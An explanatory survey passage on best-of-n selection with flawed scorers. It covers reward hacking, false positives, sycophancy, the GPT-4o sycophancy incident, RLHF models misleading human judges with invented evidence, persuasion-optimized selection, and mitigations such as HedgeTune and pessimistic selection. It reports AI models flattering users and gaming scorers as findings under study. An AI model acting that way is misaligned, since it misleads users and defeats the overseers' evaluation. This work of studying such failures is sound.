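These experiments show that scorers have biases, but most use edited responses, so they don't show how often the biases decide a real selection. *PIKA* (2025), a project that builds training data, examined which of five candidates a reward model chose for each of 5,000 prompts. The model chose the longest candidate 30.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance, though the longest may sometimes have been the best. The correlation between length and score was 0.31. *PIKA* concludes that length was not the main factor in the choices.

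A mild correlation between length and score matters more as n grows. If both were Gaussian and had this correlation within each prompt, the selected response would be 0.4 standard deviations longer than average at n = 5, 0.7 at n = 64 and 1.0 at n = 1,000. The measured correlation mixes scores from different prompts, so the correlation within a prompt could be higher or lower. Whether the extra length does harm depends on whether it adds anything the user wants.

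Correcting for one bias may also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with a penalty for every token in a response. The responses became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training caused neither problem. They conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence. The effect could be smaller in best-of-n, which can only choose among responses the base model already produces, while training can change the responses themselves.

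### Wrong answers that pass the tests

When a program can test the responses, the scorer's worst mistake is a false positive, a wrong answer that passes. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are correct, and the test passes all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 responses, 100 correct ones and 45 wrong ones pass, so only 69% of the accepted answers are correct.

More samples don't change that share, because each new response has the same chances as the last. They only make it more likely that at least one response passes. With one attempt, the user gets a correct answer 10% of the time. With ten, at least one response passes 79% of the time, and the user gets a correct answer 55% of the time. With 64, at least one almost always passes, and the user gets a correct answer about 69% of the time, which is the most that sampling can achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling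 Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that no amount of sampling lets such a model match a stronger one that is right, say, 75% of the time on its first attempt.

One study used programming problems from two benchmarks, accepted any program that passed the original tests, and then checked it with a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often produced false positives, which are programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of these models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One false positive turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they used only whole numbers. Most of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit on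 the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. A proof checker, which accepts only valid proofs, would remove that limit.

For a single problem, false positives limit accuracy but don't make it fall as the number of attempts grows. Across many problems, the share of accepted answers that are wrong can rise with more attempts. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with 90% of attempts correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. As before, 5% of wrong attempts pass. After one attempt at each problem, 6% of the accepted programs are wrong. If the model keeps trying each problem until something passes, 42% are wrong, because most late acceptances are wrong answers to hard problems.

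Whether this makes more sampling harmful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In this example, unlimited attempts raise the share of problems with a correct accepted program from 46% to 58%. That is an improvement if a wrong program is no worse than no program. But if a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the average value per problem falls from 0.35 to −1.1, counting a correct program as 1. Stroebl and colleagues used the same ratio of harm to benefit in one experiment, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested. At lower ratios, some models benefited from many more attempts.

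Results from mathematics are also more consistent with a limit on accuracy than with a decline as the number of samples grows. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with grading by hand. Accuracy generally rose with more samples under both methods, but the gap between them persisted. False positives, which automatic grading accepts and hand grading rejects, were more common on harder benchmarks.

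### Natural samples and crafted text

Someone who wants to fool a scorer can try any string of tokens, including text that no language model would write. Best-of-n selects only from responses the base model produces, so a scorer that is easy to fool deliberately can still be safe to use for selection.

Kwa and colleagues ran such a search against Starling 7B-alpha. Their program repeatedly swapped tokens in a sequence of up to 133 tokens for others that raised the score. The best result scored 2.24, while ordinary responses from Llama 2-chat averaged 0.33. The probability that Llama would write this sequence was about e^(−1340), or 1 in 10^582, so best-of-n would need around 10^582 candidates to have a good chance of finding it.

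Candidate C in the train question, by contrast, is ordinary, friendly English with a wrong time in it, and a base model could easily write something similar. The flaws that are dangerous for best-of-n are those that appear in natural text at a rate of about 1/n or more. A developer can look for them by sampling many responses from the base model and having people read the highest-scoring ones, whereas a search for adversarial text could find thousands of flaws that never matter.

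If other people can submit candidates, someone who knows the scorer's weakness can write a response that exploits it and wins in a pool of any size. Reinforcement learning also carries a greater risk of exploiting such weaknesses than selection does, because training can teach the model to often write responses that it would almost never have written before.

### Why a decline is possible but not inevitable

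The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues shows that the average true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, but only if the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. The theorem also assumes independent sampling, a bounded true reward and no two responses with the same score.

The original proof leaves out the condition on the true reward because it misapplies a rule about how often a weighted average can change sign as the weights shift. The rule requires the function being averaged to stay fixed, but in the proof that function changes with n.

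Picking the higher-scoring of two responses, instead of sampling just one, improves the true reward on average if true reward is positively correlated with rank by proxy score across all of the base model's responses. But when the best is picked from a very large number of responses, the result depends only on the true reward of those with the highest proxy scores.

| Case, as Khalaf and colleagues name it | Correlation over all responses | True reward among the very highest scores | Effect of a larger n |
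|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Positive | Rises with the score | Helps throughout |
| Reward hacking | Positive | Falls with the score | Helps, then hurts |
| Reward grokking | Negative | Rises with the score | Hurts, then helps |
| Immediate decline | Negative | Falls with the score | Hurts throughout |

Khalaf and colleagues check whether the true reward rises or falls among the very lowest scores, instead of using the correlation. This test can give the wrong answer. If the true reward rises steadily from zero over the lowest 5% of scores and falls steadily back to zero over the rest, the test predicts that selection will help at first. But the correlation is negative, and selecting from even two candidates gives a worse result than taking one.

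The name "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" overstates what the theorem proves. The theorem shows that the true reward changes direction at most once, but not that it has to change direction at all. In two of the four cases it never does, and in one of those it rises throughout.

The experiments don't show that a decline is inevitable either. One used 60,000 responses to a single prompt, with the proxy set equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where the true reward was made to fall as the proxy rose. If this region covers the top 5%, the highest-scoring of 14 or more responses comes from it more than half the time, so the decline follows from the design. With trained reward models, only some runs declined.

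Even when the true reward eventually falls as n grows, the decline may begin only at an n too large to be practical. If the base model produces a badly overrated response once in a billion samples, a pool of 1,000 candidates has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing one.

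## When responses are selected for persuading the human judge

People can overrate bad responses too, and when they do, they tend to select those responses. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes.

Suppose a panel has to choose between two answers to the train question, A, which has the right time, and C, which is friendly but has the wrong time. If haste or inattention makes each judge pick C 40% of the time, a larger panel picks C less often. But if C's confident tone misleads most readers, so that each judge picks it 60% of the time, a larger panel picks it more often.

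| Judges voting | Majority picks C if each judge does so 40% of the time | Majority picks C if each judge does so 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |

When most judges share an error, a larger pool of candidates is more likely to contain a response they overrate. Suppose 2% of the base model's responses are like C, and the panel is so large that such a response always wins. The user then gets such a response 2% of the time with a single sample, 8% with four candidates and 73% with 64.

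### Agreeable answers and correct ones

The best-studied shared error is a preference for sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts don't justify it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons. They had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. Matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors of which response people chose. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

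Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. They compared three kinds of response: a short correction, a correction with an explanation, and a response that agreed with the user. To make the agreeable responses convincing, they sampled 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response higher than the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions (those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true), it scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time.

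Five crowdworkers without internet access also compared each agreeable response with the explained correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were judging replies to someone else and had little reason to feel flattered, so their mistakes probably came from finding the false argument convincing.

### When best-of-n increases sycophancy

A scorer that sometimes gives sycophantic answers higher scores can still reduce sycophancy overall. Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to choose among up to 32 responses from a version of Claude 1.3. As the number of responses grew, the selected ones less often changed an answer to suit the user's suggestion, and less often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same reward model selected less sycophantic responses when the conversation it scored also included a request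 for truthful answers.

They also tried a harder case, instructing the base model to be sycophantic and sampling 4,096 responses to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, the response the reward model selected was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always preferred truthful responses would have selected a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, because for those misconceptions none of the 4,096 responses corrected the user. For about another 50% of the misconceptions, the base model had produced a correction, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic response higher.

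Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when selection increases sycophancy. Agreeing responses become more common exactly when the average of u^(n−1) is higher among them than among the other responses. Here u is again the share of the base model's responses that a response outscores.

The effect can reverse as the number of candidates grows. Suppose 20% of responses agree with a user's false belief. A quarter of these are so persuasive that they make up the top 5% of scores, and the rest are clumsy and make up the bottom 15%. With two candidates, the share of selected responses that agree falls to 12%. It rises to 56% with 16 candidates and 96% with 64.

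Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n became more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The researchers had sorted the prompts using responses from a different model, so this result tested whether the scores could predict the effect on new responses. Because the effect differs between prompts, an average over all of them can improve while the answers to a third of them get worse.

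### Training on human approval

Some of the most cited evidence that optimizing for approval misleads people comes from training. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

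The rewards used in training imitated human judgement. For reading, one reward model was trained on general chatbot preferences and another on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the language model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. The table shows how the training affected the human judges. The last column covers only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training.

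| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, judged arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Judges approved answers more often, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that the student judges wrote. The students tried at least as hard when judging the trained model's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the original model's.

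In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious problems in the code behind these results. The training program cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In 86% to 88% of cases, the language model couldn't have worked out the answer from what was left. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how right it sounded.

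The critics fixed these problems for the reading task with the general reward model, and also switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't rerun the other two settings or repeat the human evaluation. A version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers, who argue that many developers cut long texts in training and that hiding the passage imitates the situation of real judges who have no time to check a long source.

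The critique greatly weakens the case that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The human results still show what can happen when neither the model nor the scorer has the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, which leaves only plausibility to optimize. A developer who uses best-of-n to answer questions about a document can create the same problem by giving the scorer the answers without the document.

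The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no measurements of the ratings' effect alone.

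OpenAI also relied on human approval when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. It was choosing between two models, and it chose the more agreeable one. An earlier note, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Adding more users to the same test might not have helped, since many people can like a flattering answer at first.

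### What carries over to selection

Unlike training, best-of-n can't make a rare trick common. If one response in 10,000 contains a convincing invented quotation, best-of-16 returns such a response at most 0.16% of the time, even if every judge believes the quotation. The results from Wen and colleagues and the GPT-4o case therefore show what people will approve of, but not how often selection alone would return it.

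Sycophantic responses are fairly common in the models that developers sample from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each training stage of three open models, using three benchmarks. When the models had learned only from example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. On a benchmark of personal advice and assumptions, the models scored between 74% and 84% before preference training.

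Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that one form of sycophancy, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models trained only to predict text but present in every later version they tested. The two papers disagree somewhat about where sycophancy begins, but a developer using best-of-n normally samples from one of these later versions. The pool will therefore often contain sycophantic candidates that the scorer has to avoid.

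In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that selection alone can make a model more persuasive. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's political opinion. At every turn of a new conversation, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from at least 12 candidates. With two open Llama models, this raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. For the smaller model, the average change rose from about 6 points to 9.

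The gain was only 0.6 points on average for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less, giving the reward model less to choose from. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that the methods that made models more persuasive systematically made their claims less accurate. Persuasion was the explicit goal of this experiment, so the results show what selection can do, not what a reward model for helpfulness would do by accident.

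### When a friendly answer is the better one

Judges can have good reasons to prefer a clear, warm or agreeable response. A user who is right should hear that they are right, and someone who has had bad news may reasonably prefer a kind answer to a blunt one. Even the 95% result for the Claude 2 reward model partly reflects a legitimate preference, because the agreeable responses gave arguments, unlike the short corrections. When an explanation was added to the correction, it usually won.

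Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested this view on three collections of human comparisons. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

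| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. In Chatbot Arena, however, people favored agreement most strongly when the user's moral claim was invalid. Its judges are members of the public choosing the response they like, while HH-RLHF used crowdworkers and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently depending on the role they are given. If so, a developer can remove some of the errors that judges share by changing their instructions, but not by adding more judges.

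As with length, selection can amplify a small preference for agreeableness. If agreeableness and scores were both Gaussian, the overall gap for HH-RLHF, counting ties as half, would imply a correlation of about 0.17 between the two. The highest-scoring of 64 responses would then be about 0.4 standard deviations more agreeable than average.

A practical test is whether people would still prefer the response if they knew everything relevant about it. Someone who prefers C for its tone will stop preferring it once they learn that following it would make them miss the train. The test is harder to apply to personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated its responses higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but were less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic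 responses mentioned the other person less often, which suggests these users approved of advice that left out something important.

### Helping people to judge

It helps judges if each response cites its sources, as WebGPT's answers did. Nakano and colleagues argue that people find it much easier to check whether a source supports a claim than whether the claim is true, and that labelers agree more when they check sources. Copying passages directly from the source also prevents the model from inventing quotations.

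Nakano and colleagues warn that their method rewards models for picking references that labelers will find convincing, even if they don't represent the evidence fairly, so an answer can mislead even when its quotations are real. Best-of-64 adds to this risk. Each candidate has its own references, and the reward model may pick an answer because its sources look impressive. One WebGPT answer relied on a poor source to claim that wishes can come true by the power of thought. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, which can lead users to trust them too much.

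More time should help when judges haven't been able to read the evidence, but it won't correct a misconception they have no means of checking. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and Wen and colleagues' judges had three minutes. The answer key for the same questions came from people without a time limit. At $16 an hour, though, a 15-minute judgement costs $4, so it is practical only for a few finalist responses.

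Expert judges can notice problems that ordinary users miss, as some of OpenAI's testers did, but they can still be misled. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues were experienced in Python, and nine of the ten made more mistakes when judging the model's programs after its training than before. The study didn't compare judges of different ability, so it can't show how much better stronger programmers would have done.

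A language model can also write a critique of each candidate for the judge to read. For C, the model might write that leaving at 14:15 gets the user to the station at 14:50, just as the train leaves. The judge can check this in seconds, but would need more attention to notice the mistake unaided. Critiques are less useful when the judge can't check them, because a persuasive objection to a correct answer can mislead as much as a persuasive wrong answer. Nakano and colleagues suggest debate, in which models look for evidence on both sides. Wen and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested critiques, debate and similar aids on subtle errors that mislead people, the errors that selection by human approval is most likely to miss.

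## Whether to take the top score, and what else to do

Whether best-of-n is optimal when the scorer makes mistakes depends on how one measures success and the scorer's errors. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can fall well short of the best possible result, however carefully the developer chooses n. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, March 2026) uses different measures and proves that best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n. Both papers conclude that too large an n can make the answers worse.

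### When average quality is the goal

Huang and colleagues measure a scorer by its squared error, the average of (score − true reward)² over the base model's responses. The square root of this average, ε, is the typical size of an error. They judge a selection rule by the average true reward of the responses it returns. The rule's regret is how far this average falls below that of a target, such as returning only the base model's best 1% of responses.

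How hard a target is to match depends on how many times more likely the target makes its responses than the base model does. C is the average of this ratio over the responses the target returns. If the target returns only the best 1% of the base model's responses, C is 100.

No rule can guarantee a regret much below √C·ε, even with unlimited samples. For best-of-n, with true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, the guarantee is roughly

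regret ≤ C/n + √n·ε

if we leave out constants and logarithms. The first term shrinks because a larger pool is more likely to contain responses as good as the target's. The second grows because selection can make a response up to n times as likely, which can multiply the average squared error by up to n.

Suppose the scorer overrates one response in 400 by 0.2 and scores the rest exactly right. Its average squared error is 0.2²/400 = 0.0001, so ε is 0.01. A pool of 400 has a 63% chance of containing an overrated response. If that response outscores the others, the user gets an answer 0.2 worse than its score, an error 20 times ε.

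With the best choice of n, the guarantee for best-of-n shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the limit for any rule shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the scorer's errors ten times smaller would improve the limit tenfold but would improve the guarantee for best-of-n less than fivefold. A better proof couldn't close this gap, because for every n there is a case in which best-of-n does this badly.

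The gap closes if the target doesn't make any response much more likely than the base model does. This holds when every answer is either right or wrong, because a target that returns a random right answer makes all right answers more likely by the same factor. Huang and colleagues prove that a well-tuned best-of-n comes close to the limit in this case. Their criticism therefore applies mainly to tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as writing an essay.

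### When winning comparisons is the goal

Sriraman and Block measure a scorer by its pairwise error, the share of pairs of base model responses that the score and the true reward rank differently (a pair tied under only one of them counts as half). They judge a selection rule by its win rate against the base model. Multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not the pairwise error or the response that best-of-n selects, so pairwise error is closer to how best-of-n uses the scores. It is also closer to how developers train reward models.

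If e is the pairwise error, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of the target's by at most roughly

n·e + excess(n)

where excess(n) is the part of the target's probability that lies above n times the base model's. For a target that returns the best 1% of responses, the excess is zero once n reaches 100. The first term again reflects that selection makes a response at most n times as likely, so disagreements can become at most n times as common.

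Sriraman and Block also prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no rule that works by sampling and scoring can guarantee a smaller shortfall than best-of-n with the right n. Too large an n still does harm. In the earlier example, the scorer always gives its top score to a bad response that occurs once in 1,000. This flaw affects only 0.2% of pairs, yet best-of-1,000 returns the bad response most of the time.

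These theorems describe the worst case and how it improves as scorers get better, but a developer can't use them to choose n. For a reward model that gets 20% of pairs wrong, n·e reaches 1 at n = 5. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the theorems guarantee nothing for five or more candidates. Real reward models of about this accuracy often help with far more candidates than that.

### Ninety-nine wins and one disaster

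Suppose a chatbot answers questions about drug doses, and an ordinary answer is worth 50 points. Selector A returns a slightly clearer answer, worth 52, in 99% of cases and a fatal dose, worth −10,000, in the other 1%. Selector B returns an answer worth 60 in 80% of cases and one worth 49 in the other 20%.

| Selector | Win rate against an ordinary answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50.0 |
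| A | 99% | −48.5 |
| B | 80% | 57.8 |

A has an almost perfect win rate, but its average true reward is much lower than with no selection. The win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is, because a fatal answer and an answer worth 49 each count as one lost comparison.

The two measures of scorer error differ in the same way. Suppose fatal answers made up 1% of the base model's responses and a scorer rated them at 52. Its pairwise error would be at most 2%, but its average squared error would be about a million. Assuming a small squared error therefore means assuming that the scorer makes no such mistake. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that a small pairwise error doesn't guarantee a good average reward. They also point out that the hard cases in the earlier proofs consist of rare responses that greatly affect the average but hardly change the win rate.

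Their argument for using win rates is that people reveal the true reward only through comparisons, so its numerical value may mean little. This is persuasive for advertising slogans, where one bad choice does about as much harm as another, but less so for drug doses, where we can count injuries without asking anyone to compare answers. When a few mistakes would be far worse than the rest, a developer should look at average harm as well as the win rate.

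If every response is either right or wrong, the win rate and the average reward rank selectors in the same order, and both papers favor a well-tuned best-of-n.

### Choosing n from a sample of true rewards

The simplest safeguard is to use the n at which the true reward peaks. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm for this, HedgeTune:

1. Sample many responses and record a proxy score and a true reward for each.
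2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile u, the share of responses that it outscores.
3. Express the average true reward of the winner as a function of n. The percentile of the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), so this average is the integral of r(u)·n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u.
4. Find the n at which the slope of this function is zero, and round it to a whole number.

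Suppose the true reward equals u up to the 95th percentile and is zero above it. The average true reward for best-of-n is then n/(n + 1) × 0.95^(n+1). It is 0.45 for a single response, peaks at 0.62 for n = 4 and drops to 0.04 for n = 64.

The slope can also be zero at the worst n, if selection first hurts and then helps as n grows. Computing the whole curve is safer and needs no further data.

HedgeTune adds no computation when the system runs, but it needs true rewards for the calibration sample. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a model judge or from a reward model that takes too much compute for everyday use. Mistakes by that judge or reward model then also affect the chosen n. A developer who has only human comparisons can compare the responses selected at a few values of n. Either way, a single n for all prompts will be too large for some and too small for others.

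### Spreading the choice over several high scores

Soft best-of-n also samples n candidates and scores them, but then it draws one at random, with higher scores more likely to be drawn. If candidate i has score sᵢ, its chance is

exp(b·sᵢ) / [exp(b·s₁) + … + exp(b·sₙ)]

The number b is the inverse temperature. At zero, every candidate has the same chance, and as b grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n.

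Huang and colleagues' pessimistic rule, InferenceTimePessimism, makes the chances grow in proportion to the score above a threshold, rather than exponentially:

1. Sample n candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if its score is below the threshold λ. Choose λ so that the weights average 1. A larger β spreads the choice more widely.
3. Draw responses in turn and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted.

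The table shows the chances for three candidates with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0.

| Rule | Score 2 | Score 1.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, b = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Soft best-of-n, b = 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Soft best-of-n, b = 5 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Best-of-n | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For the pessimistic rule, λ is 1 in this example, so the weights are 2, 1 and 0.

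A third option, from Sriraman and Block, is to pick a response at random from the top-scoring 1/M of candidates. With M = 16, that means choosing from the top four of 64 candidates, or the top 63 of 1,000. If there are no more than M candidates, this is ordinary best-of-n.

Unlike best-of-n, all three rules let the developer set the selection pressure separately from the number of candidates. With the top-1/M rule, no response becomes more than about M times as likely as it is under the base model, however many candidates the developer samples. For soft best-of-n with percentiles as scores, *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) proves that the KL divergence from the base model never exceeds b nats.

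A badly overrated response affects the rules differently. Suppose the scorer that overrates one bad response in 1,000 gives those responses a score of 10, while its other scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.4. The table shows what each rule returns from a very large pool, using the setting that gives that rule its highest average true gain.

| Rule | Share of returned responses with the flaw | Average true gain, in standard deviations |
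|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 100% | −3.00 |
| Soft best-of-n, b = 0.36 | 3% | 0.26 |
| Pessimistic rule, β = 0.13 | 7% | 1.05 |
| Random choice from the top 2% | 5% | 1.49 |

Soft best-of-n does poorly because it is exponentially more likely to choose a response that scores 10 than one with an ordinary score. To keep the flawed responses out, b has to be so low that the rule hardly favors good responses either. The top-1/M rule uses only the order of the scores, so it would do equally well if the flawed responses scored 100. But best-of-n with about 60 candidates gains 1.37 on average, nearly as much as the best rule in the table. Most of the benefit comes from limiting the selection pressure, and a smaller n does that with less computation.

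Soft best-of-n also showed modest benefits in experiments. Khalaf and colleagues ran one experiment in which they made the true reward fall among the top 5% of proxy scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n at the best inverse temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with the same number of candidates. With trained reward models, it avoided the decline at large n. When the proxy always conflicted with the true reward, the best inverse temperature was zero, which means choosing a candidate at random.

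Aminian and colleagues used two reward models to choose among up to 256 responses from a small model, OLMo-2 1B, to prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. A model judge supplied the true reward. With the weaker reward model, best-of-n got worse at large n and soft best-of-n reduced the decline, but all the average harmlessness scores were within about 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Their theory gives upper limits on regret for both rules. The limit is lower for ordinary best-of-n when the reward model makes no errors and, under some conditions, lower for soft best-of-n when it does. The rule with the lower limit doesn't necessarily do better.

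*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. No single inverse temperature was best for both safety and task success under every type of scoring error.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many candidates. With μ = 3, it uses an average of four candidates, and the winner outscores 77% of the base model's responses on average, compared with 80% for best-of-4. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the proxy reward it achieves, and it has one setting to tune, whereas soft best-of-n has two. This efficiency doesn't protect against the proxy's mistakes. In their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as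 μ increased, much as it does with n.

### How the pessimistic rule performs

Huang and colleagues guarantee that, for any fixed β, the pessimistic rule's average true reward stays above a certain floor however large n becomes, though it can still decline towards that floor. With the ideal β, which is about ε/√C, the guarantee matches the best that any rule can guarantee. A developer normally knows neither ε nor C, so they have to try several values of β and measure the true reward of each.

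Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic rule on school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry exam questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH), using 8,192 responses from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Each cell in the table gives the percentage increase in accuracy over a single response, first for the pessimistic rule and then for best-of-n.

| Test | OASST, 1.4B | Gemma-RM, 2B | Llama-RM, 3B | ArmoRM, 7B |
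|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.9, −5.6 | 5.6, 4.1 | 12.0, 12.1 | 12.4, 13.1 |
| MMLU | −0.7, −5.6 | 14.3, 7.6 | 24.5, 25.4 | 21.1, 16.2 |
| MATH | 3.4, 3.3 | 18.4, 15.4 | 41.5, 41.7 | 26.7, 21.7 |

The pessimistic rule did better in 8 of the 12 cases, but most differences lie within the margins of error. The clearest exception is GSM8K with the smallest reward model, where best-of-n did worse than no selection. The comparison also favors the pessimistic rule, because the researchers used the best β for it but fixed n at 8,192 for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better in these experiments, in accuracy or the number of samples it needed. These tasks have right and wrong answers, so the theory predicts little advantage for the pessimistic rule. A test on tasks where answers are graded by quality would be more informative.

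In theory, the rule needs one set of samples to find λ and another to choose from, but the experiments used the same samples for both. Apart from sampling, the main extra work is sorting the scores.

Sriraman and Block prove that when performance is measured by win rate, the pessimistic rule's shortfall from the target can be arbitrarily many times larger than the top-1/M rule's, even with the best settings for both. They support the top-1/M rule with proofs rather than experiments, and M still needs tuning. They expect best-of-n to remain the dominant method where developers don't need a guarantee for very large n.

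*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the rule to each prompt. The method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates how concentrated they are near the maximum, assuming that the share of responses within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ = 2, 10% of responses score within 0.01 of the maximum, while with κ = 0.5, one in 10,000 does. The method moves towards the pessimistic rule when κ is large and towards best-of-n when it is small. The paper reports improvements over fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

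The method can estimate κ from the proxy scores alone, so it can adapt to a new prompt without true rewards. But the proxy scores can't show whether the high scores are correct. Many responses may score near the maximum because the scorer overrates them, or because the question is easy and they are all correct. Pessimism is harmless in the second case. The method could still take too much risk when just one badly overrated response stands out.

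### Penalizing unfamiliar responses

Another approach keeps the rule of taking the top score but changes the scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the scores of responses that look unlike those the base model usually writes. Their method, "caution", has four steps:

1. Sample responses from the base model to a set of training prompts.
2. Run the reward model on each response and record the numbers that one of its inner layers produces.
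3. Train a small second network to predict those numbers from the prompt and the response.
4. When selecting, measure the second network's squared prediction error on each candidate, multiply it by a weight and subtract it from the candidate's score. Return the candidate with the highest result.

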